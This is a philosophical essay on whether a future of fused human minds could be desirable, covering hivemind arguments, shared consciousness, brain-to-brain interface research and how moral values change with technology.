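# Could a Desirable Future Include People Who Prefer to Fuse Their Minds? Judging Preferences That Technology Might Change

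## What would it mean to fuse minds, and who thinks it could be good?

Mind fusion means joining two or more minds, partly or completely, temporarily or permanently, so that they work or feel as one. Nobody can do it yet. Philosophers discuss it partly as a possible future for humanity. It also raises an extreme version of a question that ordinary choices raise: how much weight should a person give to preferences she would acquire only by making the choice?

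Suppose a clinic offers Ana a permanent link between her brain and her partner's. Over some months, the two would come to think and feel as one mind. Ana refuses because she likes having private thoughts and wants to make her own decisions. Suppose also that if she had accepted, the fused mind would have been glad and would have refused separation as firmly as Ana now refuses fusion. Does that later gladness give her any reason to say yes today?

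Ana's refusal expresses a preference for staying separate over fusing. She would justify that preference by citing her values, the things she believes are good, which here are privacy and independence. Her preference could change without her values changing. If she learned that surgeons could reverse the link, for example, she might agree to a trial month while caring about privacy as much as before. But if she came out of the procedure unable to see why anyone would want private thoughts, her values would have changed too. Neither her present opinion nor her later one settles whether privacy is in fact good.

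Predicting a change of values also differs from endorsing it. Someone might predict, on good evidence, that most people will value fusion within a century and still think this would be a disaster, just as one can predict that a propaganda campaign will succeed without approving of it. John Danaher and Steve Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), argue that fusion could be good, but they do not base their argument on a prediction. They expect people to adopt ever closer forms of connection if the technology is convenient enough, but add that it is one thing to expect this and "another to say we should succumb to such temptation".

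### Two kinds of unity

Danaher and Petersen call what fusion would produce a "hivemind" and describe it along two dimensions. Rational unity is the degree to which several people share beliefs, aims, plans and deliberation as one agent would. Phenomenal unity, which they call "phenomenological unity", is the degree to which several people share the same felt experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or taste the same thing. A group can have a great deal of one kind of unity and almost none of the other. The degree of unity depends on how long the shared state lasts and how much the members share during it.

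| Case | Rational unity | Phenomenal unity |
|---|---|---|
| A married couple | Often high, for years | Almost none |
| A company | Moderate, and uneven | None |
| Two people who share sensations for an hour | Low | High for those sensations, but brief |
| The Borg of *Star Trek* | Near total and lasting | Near total and lasting |

Danaher and Petersen think intimate partners can often act as a single rational agent for long periods. Partners quarrel, but a single person also has conflicting wants and is still one agent. Companies share goals and plans too. In larger groups, though, Danaher and Petersen think this unity is often weak and short-lived, and they find it hard to believe that a whole nation could be one agent, given how much its members disagree. Spouses and colleagues can share goals, but they do not feel each other's toothaches. The hour of shared sensation is the opposite case,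 since one person might feel the warmth of the other's bath while the two go on disagreeing about everything. The Borg, a fictional enemy species, absorb other peoples by force into a collective that suppresses individual differences. They belong in the far corner of the graph, where both kinds of unity are highest.

Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, individual agents together form another agent with some moral significance of its own. Couples and teams may already qualify. In the narrow sense, the agents have dissolved into the collective, nobody could recover them as separate beings, and they have no moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen treat the difference as one of degree, with no sharp line.

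The narrow sense makes two separate claims, one about structure and one about morality. People might each still matter morally even if no surgeon could ever separate them. The two dimensions of unity describe how far minds have merged, but they leave open whether moral importance has moved from the members to the whole. That moral question is the subject of the dispute with individualism, the view that the separate person is the main bearer of moral importance and rights.

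For most of the paper, Danaher and Petersen defend the extreme case. They imagine that a Borg-like collective arrives on Earth tomorrow but, unlike the Borg, lets each person choose whether to merge with it. The scenario stands in for a more practical question, since they believe people are already drifting towards closer integration and must decide whether to embrace or resist it.

Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* (2024) describes a range of mergers between two people. In the mildest, an imaginary therapy patient called Sarah and her partner wear electrodes on their foreheads. Software recognises the brain patterns that go with "yes", "no" and "I love you" and sends the words to the other's earpiece in a cloned voice, while implants under the skin signal moods through warmth and vibration. Zohny and Savulescu think existing technology could in principle do all of this, but that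 it would leave the couple no more merged than any other, except that some of their messages bypass the senses. The most complete merger produces a "singular duo", a pair whose thoughts, memories and traits have blended into one new psychology. Where a real pair would fall depends on several things that might one day be measurable, including how far each can use the other's thoughts and memories, how much felt experience they share, how much information the link carries, and how quickly they merge.

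### From Churchland's link to the 2021 debate

Danaher and Petersen trace the idea of direct communication between brains back at least to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in 1962. The philosopher Paul Churchland worked out a more detailed version in 1981, starting from the ordinary brain, whose two hemispheres are physically distinct and can each function alone. The corpus callosum, a cable of about 200 million nerve fibres, connects them. Even if each fibre can take only one of two states each second, a very cautious assumption, the cable can carry more than 200 million bits per second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People born without the cable show little or no deficit, because their hemispheres seem to learn to use less direct pathways. Churchland inferred that each hemisphere in a normal brain also has to learn to use what the other sends it.

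If two hemispheres can learn to do this, Churchland asked, why not two brains? He imagined an implant that would turn neural activity into microwaves and incoming microwaves back into neural activity, with the brain's own cells growing connections to the device. People with such implants would understand each other as the hemispheres do, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally", in the words that Danaher and Petersen quote. Churchland was enthusiastic about what this might do for hockey teams and ballet companies, but he gave no ethical argument for linking anyone. His purpose was to show that science might one day replace everyday talk of beliefs and desires. His analogy also gives little evidence that two adult brains, each with decades of its own habits, could learn to do this, because the hemispheres of one brain grow up together.

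Danaher and Petersen made the ethical argument in a 2020 paper that began as an email conversation between them. Danaher recalled this in his blog post *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (2020), where he offered the paper to other philosophers for criticism "or even ridicule". They argue that moral outlooks have changed so often that people should stay open to values other than their own, and that fusion could serve goods people already recognise, such as intimacy and solving shared problems. They want readers to count the hivemind among the desirable futures for humanity, but they do not claim that it is the best one, and they insist that nobody should force it on the unwilling.

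Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, debated the idea with Danaher at a conference in February 2021, and their written exchange appeared that October. Nyholm's main reply was that people have no reason to welcome a value they might hold in future unless their present values support it. He also raised a more basic doubt about whether the idea of a shared experience makes sense.

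### Could two people have one experience?

In Nyholm's example, two people have fused their minds, and one body is too warm while the other is comfortable. If the fused mind feels only one of these states, the other body's feeling is missing. It could perhaps feel both, but the two states seem to exclude each other. If each feeling stays tied to its own body, there are still two experiences, and the minds have not fused in the phenomenal sense.

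Danaher replied that the two states might blend, or that the fused mind might have a new kind of state that neither person could have had alone. This is enough to answer a charge of outright contradiction. Ordinary minds already do something similar on a small scale. A person with one hand in hot water and the other in cold feels both at once, because each sensation has its own place in the body. "Too warm" is a harder case than "warm", because it is a judgment about one's whole condition and calls for action, such as opening a window. But a mind with bodies in two rooms could open the window in one room and keep the window in the other shut.

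Such a mind might still be unable to cope. Zohny and Savulescu suspect that a merged pair with bodies in separate places might find it impossible to get around, and they admit that they can hardly imagine what its experience would be like. Danaher appeals to new states that neither person could have had alone, but being in such a state would not be one person feeling what the other feels, which was part of what made the idea attractive.

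Partial sharing is easier to defend than complete fusion. Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, points out that philosophers who imagine connecting two brains have usually assumed that a single mind would result. He considers a different outcome, in which two people remain distinct subjects but share some experiences, so that a single experience belongs to both rather than each having a matching one. He uses a musical chord to show that this is coherent. Two people might share the experience of hearing the note D while one hears it with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. One person's overall experience is then of a major third and the other's is of a minor third, but the D contributes something of its own to each.

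One can object that context changes even the most basic parts of experience. The same patch of grey looks lighter or darker depending on what surrounds it, so perhaps no piece of experience is separable enough to share. Cochrane accepts that context matters a great deal, but replies that in many cases it changes how a person interprets a sensation or what she associates with it, not the sensation itself. He is less sure what to say about the visual illusion. If he is broadly right, another possible answer to Nyholm's case, besides Danaher's, is that both people feel the same heat but only one of them minds it. This answer still involves two subjects, so it supports the possibility of shared experience but not of a single fused mind.

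An Oxford University Press blog post on "mindmelding" also argues that connecting two people's brains could let them share one conscious state. Like Cochrane, it draws on the only living case that comes close: Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in October 2006 who are joined at the head. A thin band of neural tissue connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from all the senses except smell to the rest of the brain.

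According to the observations Cochrane collects, Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see when her own are covered, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell when and where someone touches her sister. Krista shows distaste for food that Tatiana is eating, and tries to stop her from putting ketchup on it. Each twin can move some of the limbs on the other's side. When they had a headache, Tatiana said they both had it. But after Tatiana landed on her buttock in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it and it had not hurt her. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads.

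This evidence is weaker than the twins' fame suggests. When Cochrane wrote, no thorough first-hand scientific report had appeared in the academic literature, and his main sources were newspaper articles and television documentaries, whose makers choose the most entertaining moments. The evidence for the silent conversations is what the twins and their family say. *A bond like no other*, an article in The Week, reports the family's account that the girls would get up without a word and walk over to a cup, which Tatiana would hand to Krista to drink from, but the journalist did not see this happen. As an easy test, Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

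Better observation would still leave the philosophical question open. Cochrane distinguishes three possibilities. The twins might have a single unified consciousness, which he thinks is unlikely because they have different personalities, sometimes fight, and can sleep at different times. They might share some experiences, or they might have entirely separate experiences that match because the same signals feed both brains. He argues that no practical test or report could distinguish real sharing from very good copying. For example, both twins would feel a pain in Krista's arm in either case.

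Cochrane favours the view that the twins share experiences. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where all conscious experience comes together. It seems more likely that each part of an experience has its basis wherever the brain processes that part. Krista's brain processes a pain signal from her arm in several stages before the signal reaches Tatiana's brain, so both girls would be drawing on the same content. Other theorists hold that a sensation becomes conscious only through its wider interactions across a brain, and the twins do not share most of those interactions. Cochrane answers that a process spread across the whole brain might make content conscious without moving or copying it. His argument is careful, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, so the case of the Hogan twins makes partial sharing a serious possibility without establishing it.

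The twins are also a poor model for Ana. They have been connected since before birth, and their brains developed around the connection. Neither was ever a separate adult who considered joining the other, so their case gives no evidence about how two adult brains would adapt or how anyone's values would change.

Much therefore depends on how much fusion a defender has in mind. Danaher conceded in the 2021 exchange that he slides between bold and modest versions of the claim. The bold version is that people could benefit from dissolving into a single mind, and the modest version is that they could benefit from their minds being much closer than they are now. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the label "motte and bailey" for arguers who advance a bold claim, retreat to a modest one under attack, and return to the bold one when the critics have gone. The label comes from a type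 of medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) that is hard to defend and a strong tower (the motte) to retreat to.

The same shift occurs in the 2020 paper. Danaher and Petersen say they will examine the narrow, Borg-like sense of a hivemind. But when they consider the objection that intimacy requires two separate people, they first reply that members of a hivemind in the broad sense could keep some individuality. They also defend the narrow sense, by questioning whether intimacy needs separateness at all. Still, a reader can accept the modest claim without accepting anything Ana would need to fear, and arguments for closer contact do not automatically extend to the loss of separate persons.

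### What technology can do now

In 2013, Rajesh Rao and colleagues at the University of Washington built the first human brain-to-brain interface, which recorded one person's intention to move and used it to stimulate the motor area of another person's brain. Members of the same team later connected three people. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) had five groups of three play a simple version of Tetris, in which players decide whether to rotate a falling block to fill a gap. Two players, the Senders, could see the whole screen. The third, the Receiver, controlled the block but could not see the gap.

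Each Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to say "yes" to rotating the block, or at one flashing 15 times a second to say "no". Electrodes on the scalp detected which rhythm was stronger in the Sender's brain. A magnetic coil then stimulated the visual area at the back of the Receiver's brain, strongly enough to produce a brief impression of light for "yes" but too weakly to produce one for "no". The Receiver weighed the two messages and answered using the same kind of flashing lights. The Senders saw the result and had a chance to correct it in a second round.

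Each group played 16 rounds and got 13 right on average (81.25%), well above chance. The experimenters made one Sender in each group unreliable by having the software reverse that person's message in ten rounds. The Receivers gradually learned to follow the reliable Sender, using only what arrived through the interface. On a measure of shared information that runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect communication), the reliable Senders scored 0.336 and the unreliable ones 0.051.

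This was a real advance in engineering but a very small step towards fusion. Each exchange carried a single bit, a yes or a no, and Jiang and colleagues note how much equipment it took to send it. Churchland estimated that the link between the hemispheres carries 200 million bits every second. His figure is a rough capacity and theirs is a count of messages, but a more exact comparison would not close the gap. The players also did not share an experience. The Sender saw a falling block and a flickering light, while the Receiver saw a flash that meant "rotate" only because everyone had agreed that it would. A tap on the shoulder could have served as well. The three players had about as much rational unity as people who cooperate by passing notes.

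Animal experiments have been more invasive. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Pais-Vieira's group, who used implanted electrodes to link the brains of several rats and had the network solve computational problems, including a forecast from weather data. The rats did not know that they were cooperating or what the task was. Linked brains can evidently compute something together even when the animals share no purpose.

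Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, sort such technologies by how directly they act on the brain and by how many directions information flows in. Messaging platforms rank low on both scales. Most existing brain-to-brain interfaces are direct but run mainly one way, from a few senders to a few receivers. Software that pools many people's judgements to reach a consensus is indirect, but information flows among all of them. The least developed type is direct and lets every brain both send and receive. The two scales describe the connection but not what it produces, so Lyreskog and colleagues also divide the direct technologies into weak forms, in which separate people collaborate, and strong forms, which create a new joint entity. They suggest that we may be in an era of "technologically connected minds rather than collective minds".

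Brain implants have advanced faster than brain-to-brain links. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by 28 January 2026, according to Reuters and Neuralink. Seven of its patients had their operations at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the company counted more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that a company usually relies on when it asks to sell a device. The implant is still investigational, as Hollie Silverman noted in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

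These implants help people with paralysis move a cursor, type or play a game. Fine threads in the brain record neural activity, and software turns it into commands. Other laboratories have decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words per minute, and Zohny and Savulescu also describe a decoder that uses brain scans to reconstruct a story that a person hears or imagines. All of these systems read from a brain, and anyone receiving the output still looks at a screen or listens to a voice.

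A fused mind would also need a way to write detailed thoughts or sensations into a second brain. The link would have to be fast enough and work in both directions, and both brains would have to be able to learn to use what arrives. BrainNet sent information into the brain only as a flash of light. The survey *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses this design as its example of connected brains, and presents an "Internet of Brains" as a concept that future mobile networks might make practical. Nothing built so far has given two adults one experience or one will. Zohny and Savulescu take the prospect of fusion seriously enough to advise therapists about it, but they describe present devices as far from a complete merger. In 2021, Nyholm mostly left the engineering aside and disagreed with Danaher about what people should think of fusion if it became possible.

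## What follows from the fact that moral values change?

Ana thinks that private thoughts are worth having, and most people she knows would agree. Danaher and Petersen first argue that such people should hold this opinion less firmly, because moral opinion has changed many times and may be mistaken now. They call this attitude axiological openness. Axiology is the part of moral theory that deals with what is good and bad, and an axiologically open person is willing to consider and experiment with values other than her own.

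The argument has two premises:

1. If moral norms and preferences change dramatically over time and across cultures, then people should be open to the possibility that the ones they now favour are wrong, and so be open to experimenting with others.
2. Moral norms and preferences do change in this way.

Together these imply that people should be open to other values. Danaher and Petersen add that the individualism of Western liberal societies is just one currently favoured set of norms and preferences, so people in those societies should be open to alternatives, including a society of fused minds.

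### Does a history of change give a reason for doubt?

The second premise is easy to accept. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and colonialism, denied women the legal rights of men, approved of legal torture and found homosexuality abhorrent. Few people now openly defend any of these views. Danaher explains in *Axiological Futurism* that even someone who believes in eternal moral truths can accept this history. They can hold that people's awareness of the truths changed, not the truths themselves, or that people came to understand an old value, such as justice, in a new way.

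The first premise is harder. Opinions about the planets have also changed dramatically, but astronomers do not doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun, because they can explain what earlier observers got wrong. If people can explain equally well what was wrong with slavery, the fact that it was once accepted gives them no reason to doubt their present view of it. But defenders of slavery also had theories that satisfied them, so people's confidence in a moral view is weak evidence that it is right.

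Some people would reject even this warning. The blog Cold Takes reports the objection that future people will judge us as harshly as we judge the past, but that these changes in values are random, and calling them progress is circular because it measures them by today's standards. If values only change at random, nobody was mistaken in 1780 or is mistaken now. The first premise therefore depends on the assumption that a moral outlook can be wrong by some standard other than its own.

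The premise also gives little support for the step from considering other values to experimenting with them. Ana can safely consider a life without privacy, but she might lose her privacy if she experiments with one. The argument also applies to every norm that has a history, including the norm against torture, and nobody should respond to that history by trying torture again.

Danaher and Petersen see this danger. They agree that an open mind still needs standards, and they propose to keep principles that have a long cultural pedigree or seem basic to many moral outlooks. They hope to reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her particular judgements until they fit together. This is a sensible way to separate fusion from torture. But it relies on the principles, so anyone who wants to know whether fusion is one of the good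 experiments has to examine those rather than the history of moral change.

### How recent is individualism?

The further step, about individualism, needs its own evidence. Danaher and Petersen cite J. B. Schneewind's *The Invention of Autonomy* (1998), a history of European moral philosophy, for the claim that the Western commitment to the moral importance of the individual developed slowly over several centuries. They cite Larry Siedentop's *Inventing the Individual* for a similar account. According to Siedentop, Greek societies before Socrates put the family and the state at the center of their morality. Nationalists and communitarians still compete with individualists.

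Their third example is Buddhism. Many Buddhists hold that there is no self of the kind Western individualists assume, and that giving up belief in one is a path to enlightenment. Interpretations differ, but the philosopher Monima Chadha reads the Abhidharma tradition, a leading version of Buddhism, as rejecting both a self that extends through time as the subject of a life story and a self that owns and controls its actions.

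This evidence supports the modest conclusion that human beings can build a morality around something other than the individual. As Danaher and Petersen put it, humans "are not welded to an individualistic ethos". But an idea's late arrival is not a reason to reject it, since the view that slavery is wrong also became widespread late.

The alternatives in these examples also differ from fusion. A Greek who put his family first disagreed with modern individualists about whose interests should prevail, but he still had his own thoughts and felt his own toothache. The Buddhist case supports fusion even less. If there is no self in one body, joining two bodies would not obviously create one, and a fused mind that thought of itself as a single large self might be repeating, on a larger scale, the mistake of believing in a self.

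The philosopher Tim Christie gives a reason to think that fusion would be a much larger break than any of these. In a 2009 paper he imagined a Borg-like society with a high degree of phenomenal unity and asked which moral norms would have to change there. He concluded that the differences would be so great that they are hard to imagine. If so, people today cannot properly assess such a society. Danaher and Petersen reply that only the corner of their graph where both kinds of unity are high is so alien. People could approach it gradually, and present principles could justify each small step even if the steps eventually led to a very different society.

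This reply overlooks that each step in a series can be justified without the whole series being justified. Someone may have good reason to lend a friend ten pounds on each of a thousand occasions but no good reason to give him ten thousand. Similarly, Ana might accept each small increase in sharing because it leaves her nearly as much privacy as she had the day before, and still have reason to object to a process that will leave her with none. If her principles change along the way, she will also be approving the later steps on principles she does not hold now.

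Another difficulty is that the examples of past moral error are awkward to use against individualism. Societies disregarded the claims of individual slaves, women, gay people and prisoners under torture, and the reforms gave these people rights of their own. If these reforms are the evidence that moral opinion can go badly wrong, much of that evidence consists of individualists correcting older outlooks.

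Danaher describes three ways in which a system of values can change. People can widen or narrow the circle of beings who matter, add or remove goods, or rank the beings or the goods differently. A defender can reply that abolition widened the circle, or raised the rank of people already inside it, and left open whether its members must be separate persons. This reply removes the awkwardness, but if past reforms concerned a different question, they also offer little guidance on whether the circle's members should merge their minds.

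### Change, error and improvement

A reader could draw three conclusions from the openness argument: that people's values may change, that their present values may be wrong, and that fusion may be good. The premises strongly support the first. They give some support to the second, provided there is a standard by which values can be wrong. They support the third only in the weakest sense of "may", in which nothing yet rules it out, and very little else is ruled out in that sense either. Danaher himself mentions a world in which the only good anyone recognises is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. That world is possible in the same sense, but nobody should prepare for it.

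Nyholm makes a related objection in Danaher and Nyholm's *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), the written version of their debate. He argues that past changes in values support only a value-neutral prediction that values may change again, and that this prediction gives nobody a reason to welcome a new value that present values do not support.

Danaher replies that the argument is meant to weaken a bias in favour of present values, and that other arguments are needed to show that a hivemind society is desirable. This is consistent with the 2020 paper, where Danaher and Petersen introduce the argument as a "warm-up" and say that it is not intended to prove that conclusion. So Nyholm is right about the logic, and Danaher does not dispute it, but they disagree about how valuable it is to weaken the bias.

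Someone who rejects fusion simply because it is strange should learn from the history of moral change that strangeness is poor evidence of wrongness. But Ana refuses for the sake of privacy and independence, and the fact that values change is no specific reason to doubt the worth of either. Danaher and Petersen recommend fusion partly for the sake of intimacy, and ideas about intimacy have changed too. If a history of change is enough to weaken Ana's attachment to privacy, it should also weaken her partner's hopes for a more perfect closeness.

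### Is some present norm probably a disaster?

A stronger argument from history starts from moral error, not just moral change. Evan Williams, in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), argues that modern Western society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it. He writes for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that a whole society can get wrong. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. His main examples are slavery and the Holocaust.

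Williams gives two arguments. The inductive one is that almost every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were acting well. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. We have much the same kind of evidence about our society as the Romans had about theirs, so we probably have blind spots too.

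Even if a free press and centuries of recorded argument make modern societies better at finding their moral mistakes, they may not have found them all. Williams adds that a generation free of moral error would probably follow one that had very little left to correct, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. Danaher, discussing Williams on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), points out that many people are unsure whether to give more to charity, whether to eat meat, and how far to favour their families over distant strangers. Each doubt makes it more likely that later generations will know something about morality that we do not.

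Williams judges past societies by present values, but the charge that this is circular does little to weaken his argument. If present values are correct, nearly every earlier society was badly wrong, and ours would have to be a remarkable exception. If they are incorrect, our society is wrong too, as he concludes.

The second argument is disjunctive, meaning that it concerns the chance that at least one of many claims is true. Suppose a person is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices is not a catastrophe, and that the questions are independent. Her confidence that none of them is a catastrophe should then be 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. She should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one is catastrophic, even though she is rightly confident about each.

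The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If the 15 beliefs all stood or fell together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 5 per cent. If no two of the possible catastrophes could occur together, it would be 15 times 5, or 75 per cent. Williams thinks that many of them do exclude each other, since a society cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks that a complete list would be much longer than 15 and that some items on it deserve more than 5 per cent. On the other hand, people often learn their moral beliefs together from the same parents and teachers, which makes shared errors more likely. The figure of 46 per cent is a good illustration of the reasoning, but not an estimate.

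Even if the general worry is sound, it gives very little support to fusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40 per cent chance that exactly one present norm is badly wrong, and that individualism is one of 20 equally suspect norms. If individualism is the wrong one, there are ten equally likely ways to correct it, and fusion is only one of them. Others include giving more weight to families, nations or ecosystems, or protecting individuals differently.

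| Claim | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Some present norm is badly wrong | 40% |
| The wrong norm is individualism | 40% ÷ 20 = 2% |
| Individualism is wrong and fusion is the right correction | 2% ÷ 10 = 0.2% |

Doubling the first figure to 80 per cent would raise the last only to 0.4 per cent. Better evidence that people make moral mistakes would therefore barely help a defender of fusion, who needs evidence about fusion itself. The equal shares are artificial, and someone who thinks individualism is especially suspect can give it a larger share. But they need a reason for doing so, and the fact that values change can't be that reason, because it applies equally to all 20 norms.

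A small probability can still deserve attention if the stakes are high, but the stakes are high on both sides, since fusion could itself be the mistake. To show that a society might overlook a catastrophe entirely, Williams considers the possibility that the cable between the brain's hemispheres lets a dominant consciousness in one hemisphere give orders to a subordinate one in the other, rather than uniting the two hemispheres in one consciousness. In the worst case, America would contain 300 million unnoticed slaves. Williams does not suggest that this is likely. But Churchland took the same cable as his model for linking two people, and a link between Ana and her partner could go wrong in the same way, with one mind ruling and the other unable to complain.

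Williams's practical advice also fits badly with rushing into new ways of living. Since nobody knows which practice is the catastrophic one, he recommends treating intellectual progress as urgent, saving resources, and staying flexible enough to change course quickly. Permanent fusion would remove that flexibility. Danaher and Petersen similarly suggest that people try moderate degrees of fusion before any irreversible step.

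### How technology changes values

People who expect attitudes to fusion to change usually expect technology to change them. Danaher has proposed "axiological futurism", the systematic study of how human values could change. It would cover both how values are likely to change (its descriptive branch) and how they should (its normative branch). Danaher thinks even people who are sure their values are correct have a reason to take part, because they may want to protect those values.

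Danaher divides the causes of change into intellectual and material ones. New arguments can expose contradictions in people's beliefs, and new machines can make new actions possible or give people new metaphors for understanding the world. He thinks it is probably no accident that governments abolished slavery after the industrial revolution began, since machines had removed some of the need for slave labour. He expects these causes to influence each other, because people build technologies to serve their existing values, and the technologies then change what they value.

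In *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (2022), Hopster, Arora and colleagues examine cases of what they call technomoral revolutions. These are radical changes, for better or worse, in the morally significant practices of a group or society, in which technology plays a noteworthy role. Hopster and colleagues reject the idea that technology determines a society's morals. It is one cause among several, and sometimes it only enables or triggers a change that has other sources.

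One of their cases is the end of duelling in Britain. In early modern Europe, aristocratic men fought duels to defend their honour against an insult or an accusation of theft. Some people argued that the custom made gentlemen treat one another courteously and as equals. Many others made moral arguments against duelling at the height of its popularity, but gentlemen kept fighting. By the mid-nineteenth century, the practice had died out in Britain.

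The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah explains this by a change in the link between duelling and honour. The aristocracy was losing status, and businessmen and tradesmen had begun to fight duels as well, so duelling no longer gave gentlemen the honour they wanted from it. Hopster and colleagues propose that pistols, whose role Appiah had overlooked, helped duelling spread to the middle class. This is plausible, because fencing takes years of practice, which a gentleman could find time for more easily than a shopkeeper, while a man can learn to fire a pistol fairly quickly.

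On this account, the practice lost its point when a weapon helped different people take it up, and nobody had to refute the code of honour. A brain link could change the meaning of private thought in a similar way. If most couples in Ana's town had one, her refusal, which now expresses independence, might come to suggest that she had something to hide. Her neighbours might come to disapprove of privacy without hearing any new argument against it.

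Such a history would make the neighbours' agreement poor evidence about the value of privacy, because they would have changed their minds whether or not privacy was good. It would not show that the new attitude was wrong. Machines may have helped to end slavery, but slavery was wrong regardless of what helped to end it.

### Responding to a moral revolution that has not happened yet

In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Jeroen Hopster distinguish eight answers to what the prospect of future moral revolutions means for people's moral outlook now. They classify the answers without defending any of them, partly by asking whether each concerns what people should do or what they should believe. They also ask how far each answer depends on ethical assumptions and on metaethical ones, that is, assumptions about what morality is. For example, someone who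 thinks values merely drift cannot treat the opinions of later generations as evidence of moral truth.

The responses also vary with how certain people are about the future. Danaher listed this among the key insights when he announced the paper in a *Philosophical Disquisitions* post (2022). Some proposals require more certainty than others. Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* that American judges have sometimes decided constitutional cases partly from a wish to be on the right side of history. Such a judge needs to know which way opinion will move and to believe that this is the right direction. Someone who wants to defend a present value against the future needs a similar forecast, but believes the change will be a mistake. Williams's advice to save resources and stay flexible requires much less certainty, since anyone who suspects that something is wrong now can follow it without knowing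 what the future will bring.

Greater certainty that people will come to want fusion would change what people should do now more than what they should think of fusion. Suppose Ana's government learned for certain that most citizens would want fused minds by 2100. It would have good reason to start work on safety rules and on protection for those who refuse. But it would not yet know that fusion is good, and how much the citizens' opinion counted as evidence would depend on why they changed their minds. If they had studied long experience of fusion and found their earlier fears mistaken, their opinion would be some evidence in its favour. If they had changed their minds because employers stopped hiring people without a link, it would be almost none.

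Even the practical case for preparing is less clear when people don't know how their values will change. They might come to value fusion, or they might react against constant connection and value solitude more than they do now. A government could plan for both by protecting people's freedom to connect and to disconnect, but it could not sensibly restructure society around either outcome.

### Is a future preference for fusion realistic?

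There are far too many possible futures to prepare for them all, so Hopster argues in *Future value change* (2022) that people who study changes in values should restrict themselves to realistic possibilities. A possibility is real at a given moment if it could still come about given how the world is then. It is realistic if people judge it to be real, to the best of their knowledge. They must have some positive support for that judgment, such as a precedent or a well-understood mechanism that could bring the possibility about, and know of nothing that rules it out. Hopster sets aside the future in which only knee-scratching matters because nothing supports it, even though nothing strictly excludes it.

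Whether a preference for fusion passes depends on which preference we mean. A growing preference for closer connection passes easily. People already share photographs, messages and locations that earlier generations kept to themselves. Danaher and Petersen describe how this trend might continue. At first, someone might press a button on her skull to send her husband a silent message at a dull party. Later, a grandmother might watch through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps. The later stages need technology that nobody has, but the desire for closer connection is already familiar.

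There is a weaker case for expecting many separate people to want to fuse completely. People can want something before the technology exists, as they did with flight, and a few philosophers already find fusion attractive. Buddhist and communal traditions offer a partial precedent, because their followers value the self less than individualists do. But there is no clear precedent for a whole society wanting to merge irreversibly. A gradual move toward fusion may also stop before it is complete. Danaher and Petersen's imagined button comes with encryption and detailed control over who can send a message and when. People who enjoy that control may want to keep it, in which case the convenience that makes the early steps attractive would be a reason to refuse the last one.

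The preference that matters most in Ana's story is the fused mind's gladness after the operation, which cannot exist until a fused mind does. BrainNet carried a yes or a no between people, and no known mechanism would turn two adults into one subject. By Hopster's standard, a fused mind is not yet a realistic possibility, but it could become one as the world changes.

A possibility that fails the test today should get low priority, but it should still be kept in mind. Hopster himself stresses that moral change is surprisingly open-ended. He notes that sustainability became a clearly stated and widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and that it does not seem to reduce to any older good. Someone looking for precedents in 1850 would probably have missed it. Requiring positive support keeps people from wasting time on idle speculation, but it will sometimes exclude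 changes that later happen.

Hopster's second proposal makes such mistakes less harmful. He thinks that when deciding what to do, people should first identify the changes that would cause serious harm and then ask which of those are realistic. He takes the idea from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic Gulf Stream would overturn this century. Hopster thinks planners should probably still count this as a realistic possibility, and the harm would be great enough to matter.

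With mind fusion, the first change to worry about may be that people stop caring about mental privacy while links are still crude and before anyone has found a safe way to remove them. This would be a fairly modest change, and it could happen without any minds fusing. There is a partial precedent, since Hopster observes that privacy has already changed from a mainly physical idea to one about information. He advises engineers to make designs adaptable, so that they can limit the damage if values move in a harmful direction. Ana's clinic could follow this advice by offering only links that a patient can switch off and a surgeon can remove, even if no customer ever asked for either.

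## Must a future preference be judged by the values we hold now?

In his debate with Danaher, Nyholm argued that a possible future value is welcome only if some value that people hold now supports the change. Support from one present value can be enough, but support from a wide set of them is better. Because this test still allows people to adopt new values, his position is a cautious form of axiological openness.

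His example is someone who comes to value work less for the sake of friendship. A lawyer who takes pride in working most weekends might realise that she has not seen her closest friends for months. Because she already cares about them, she has a reason to welcome coming to care less about work. A mere forecast that most lawyers lose interest in their work by fifty would give her no such reason.

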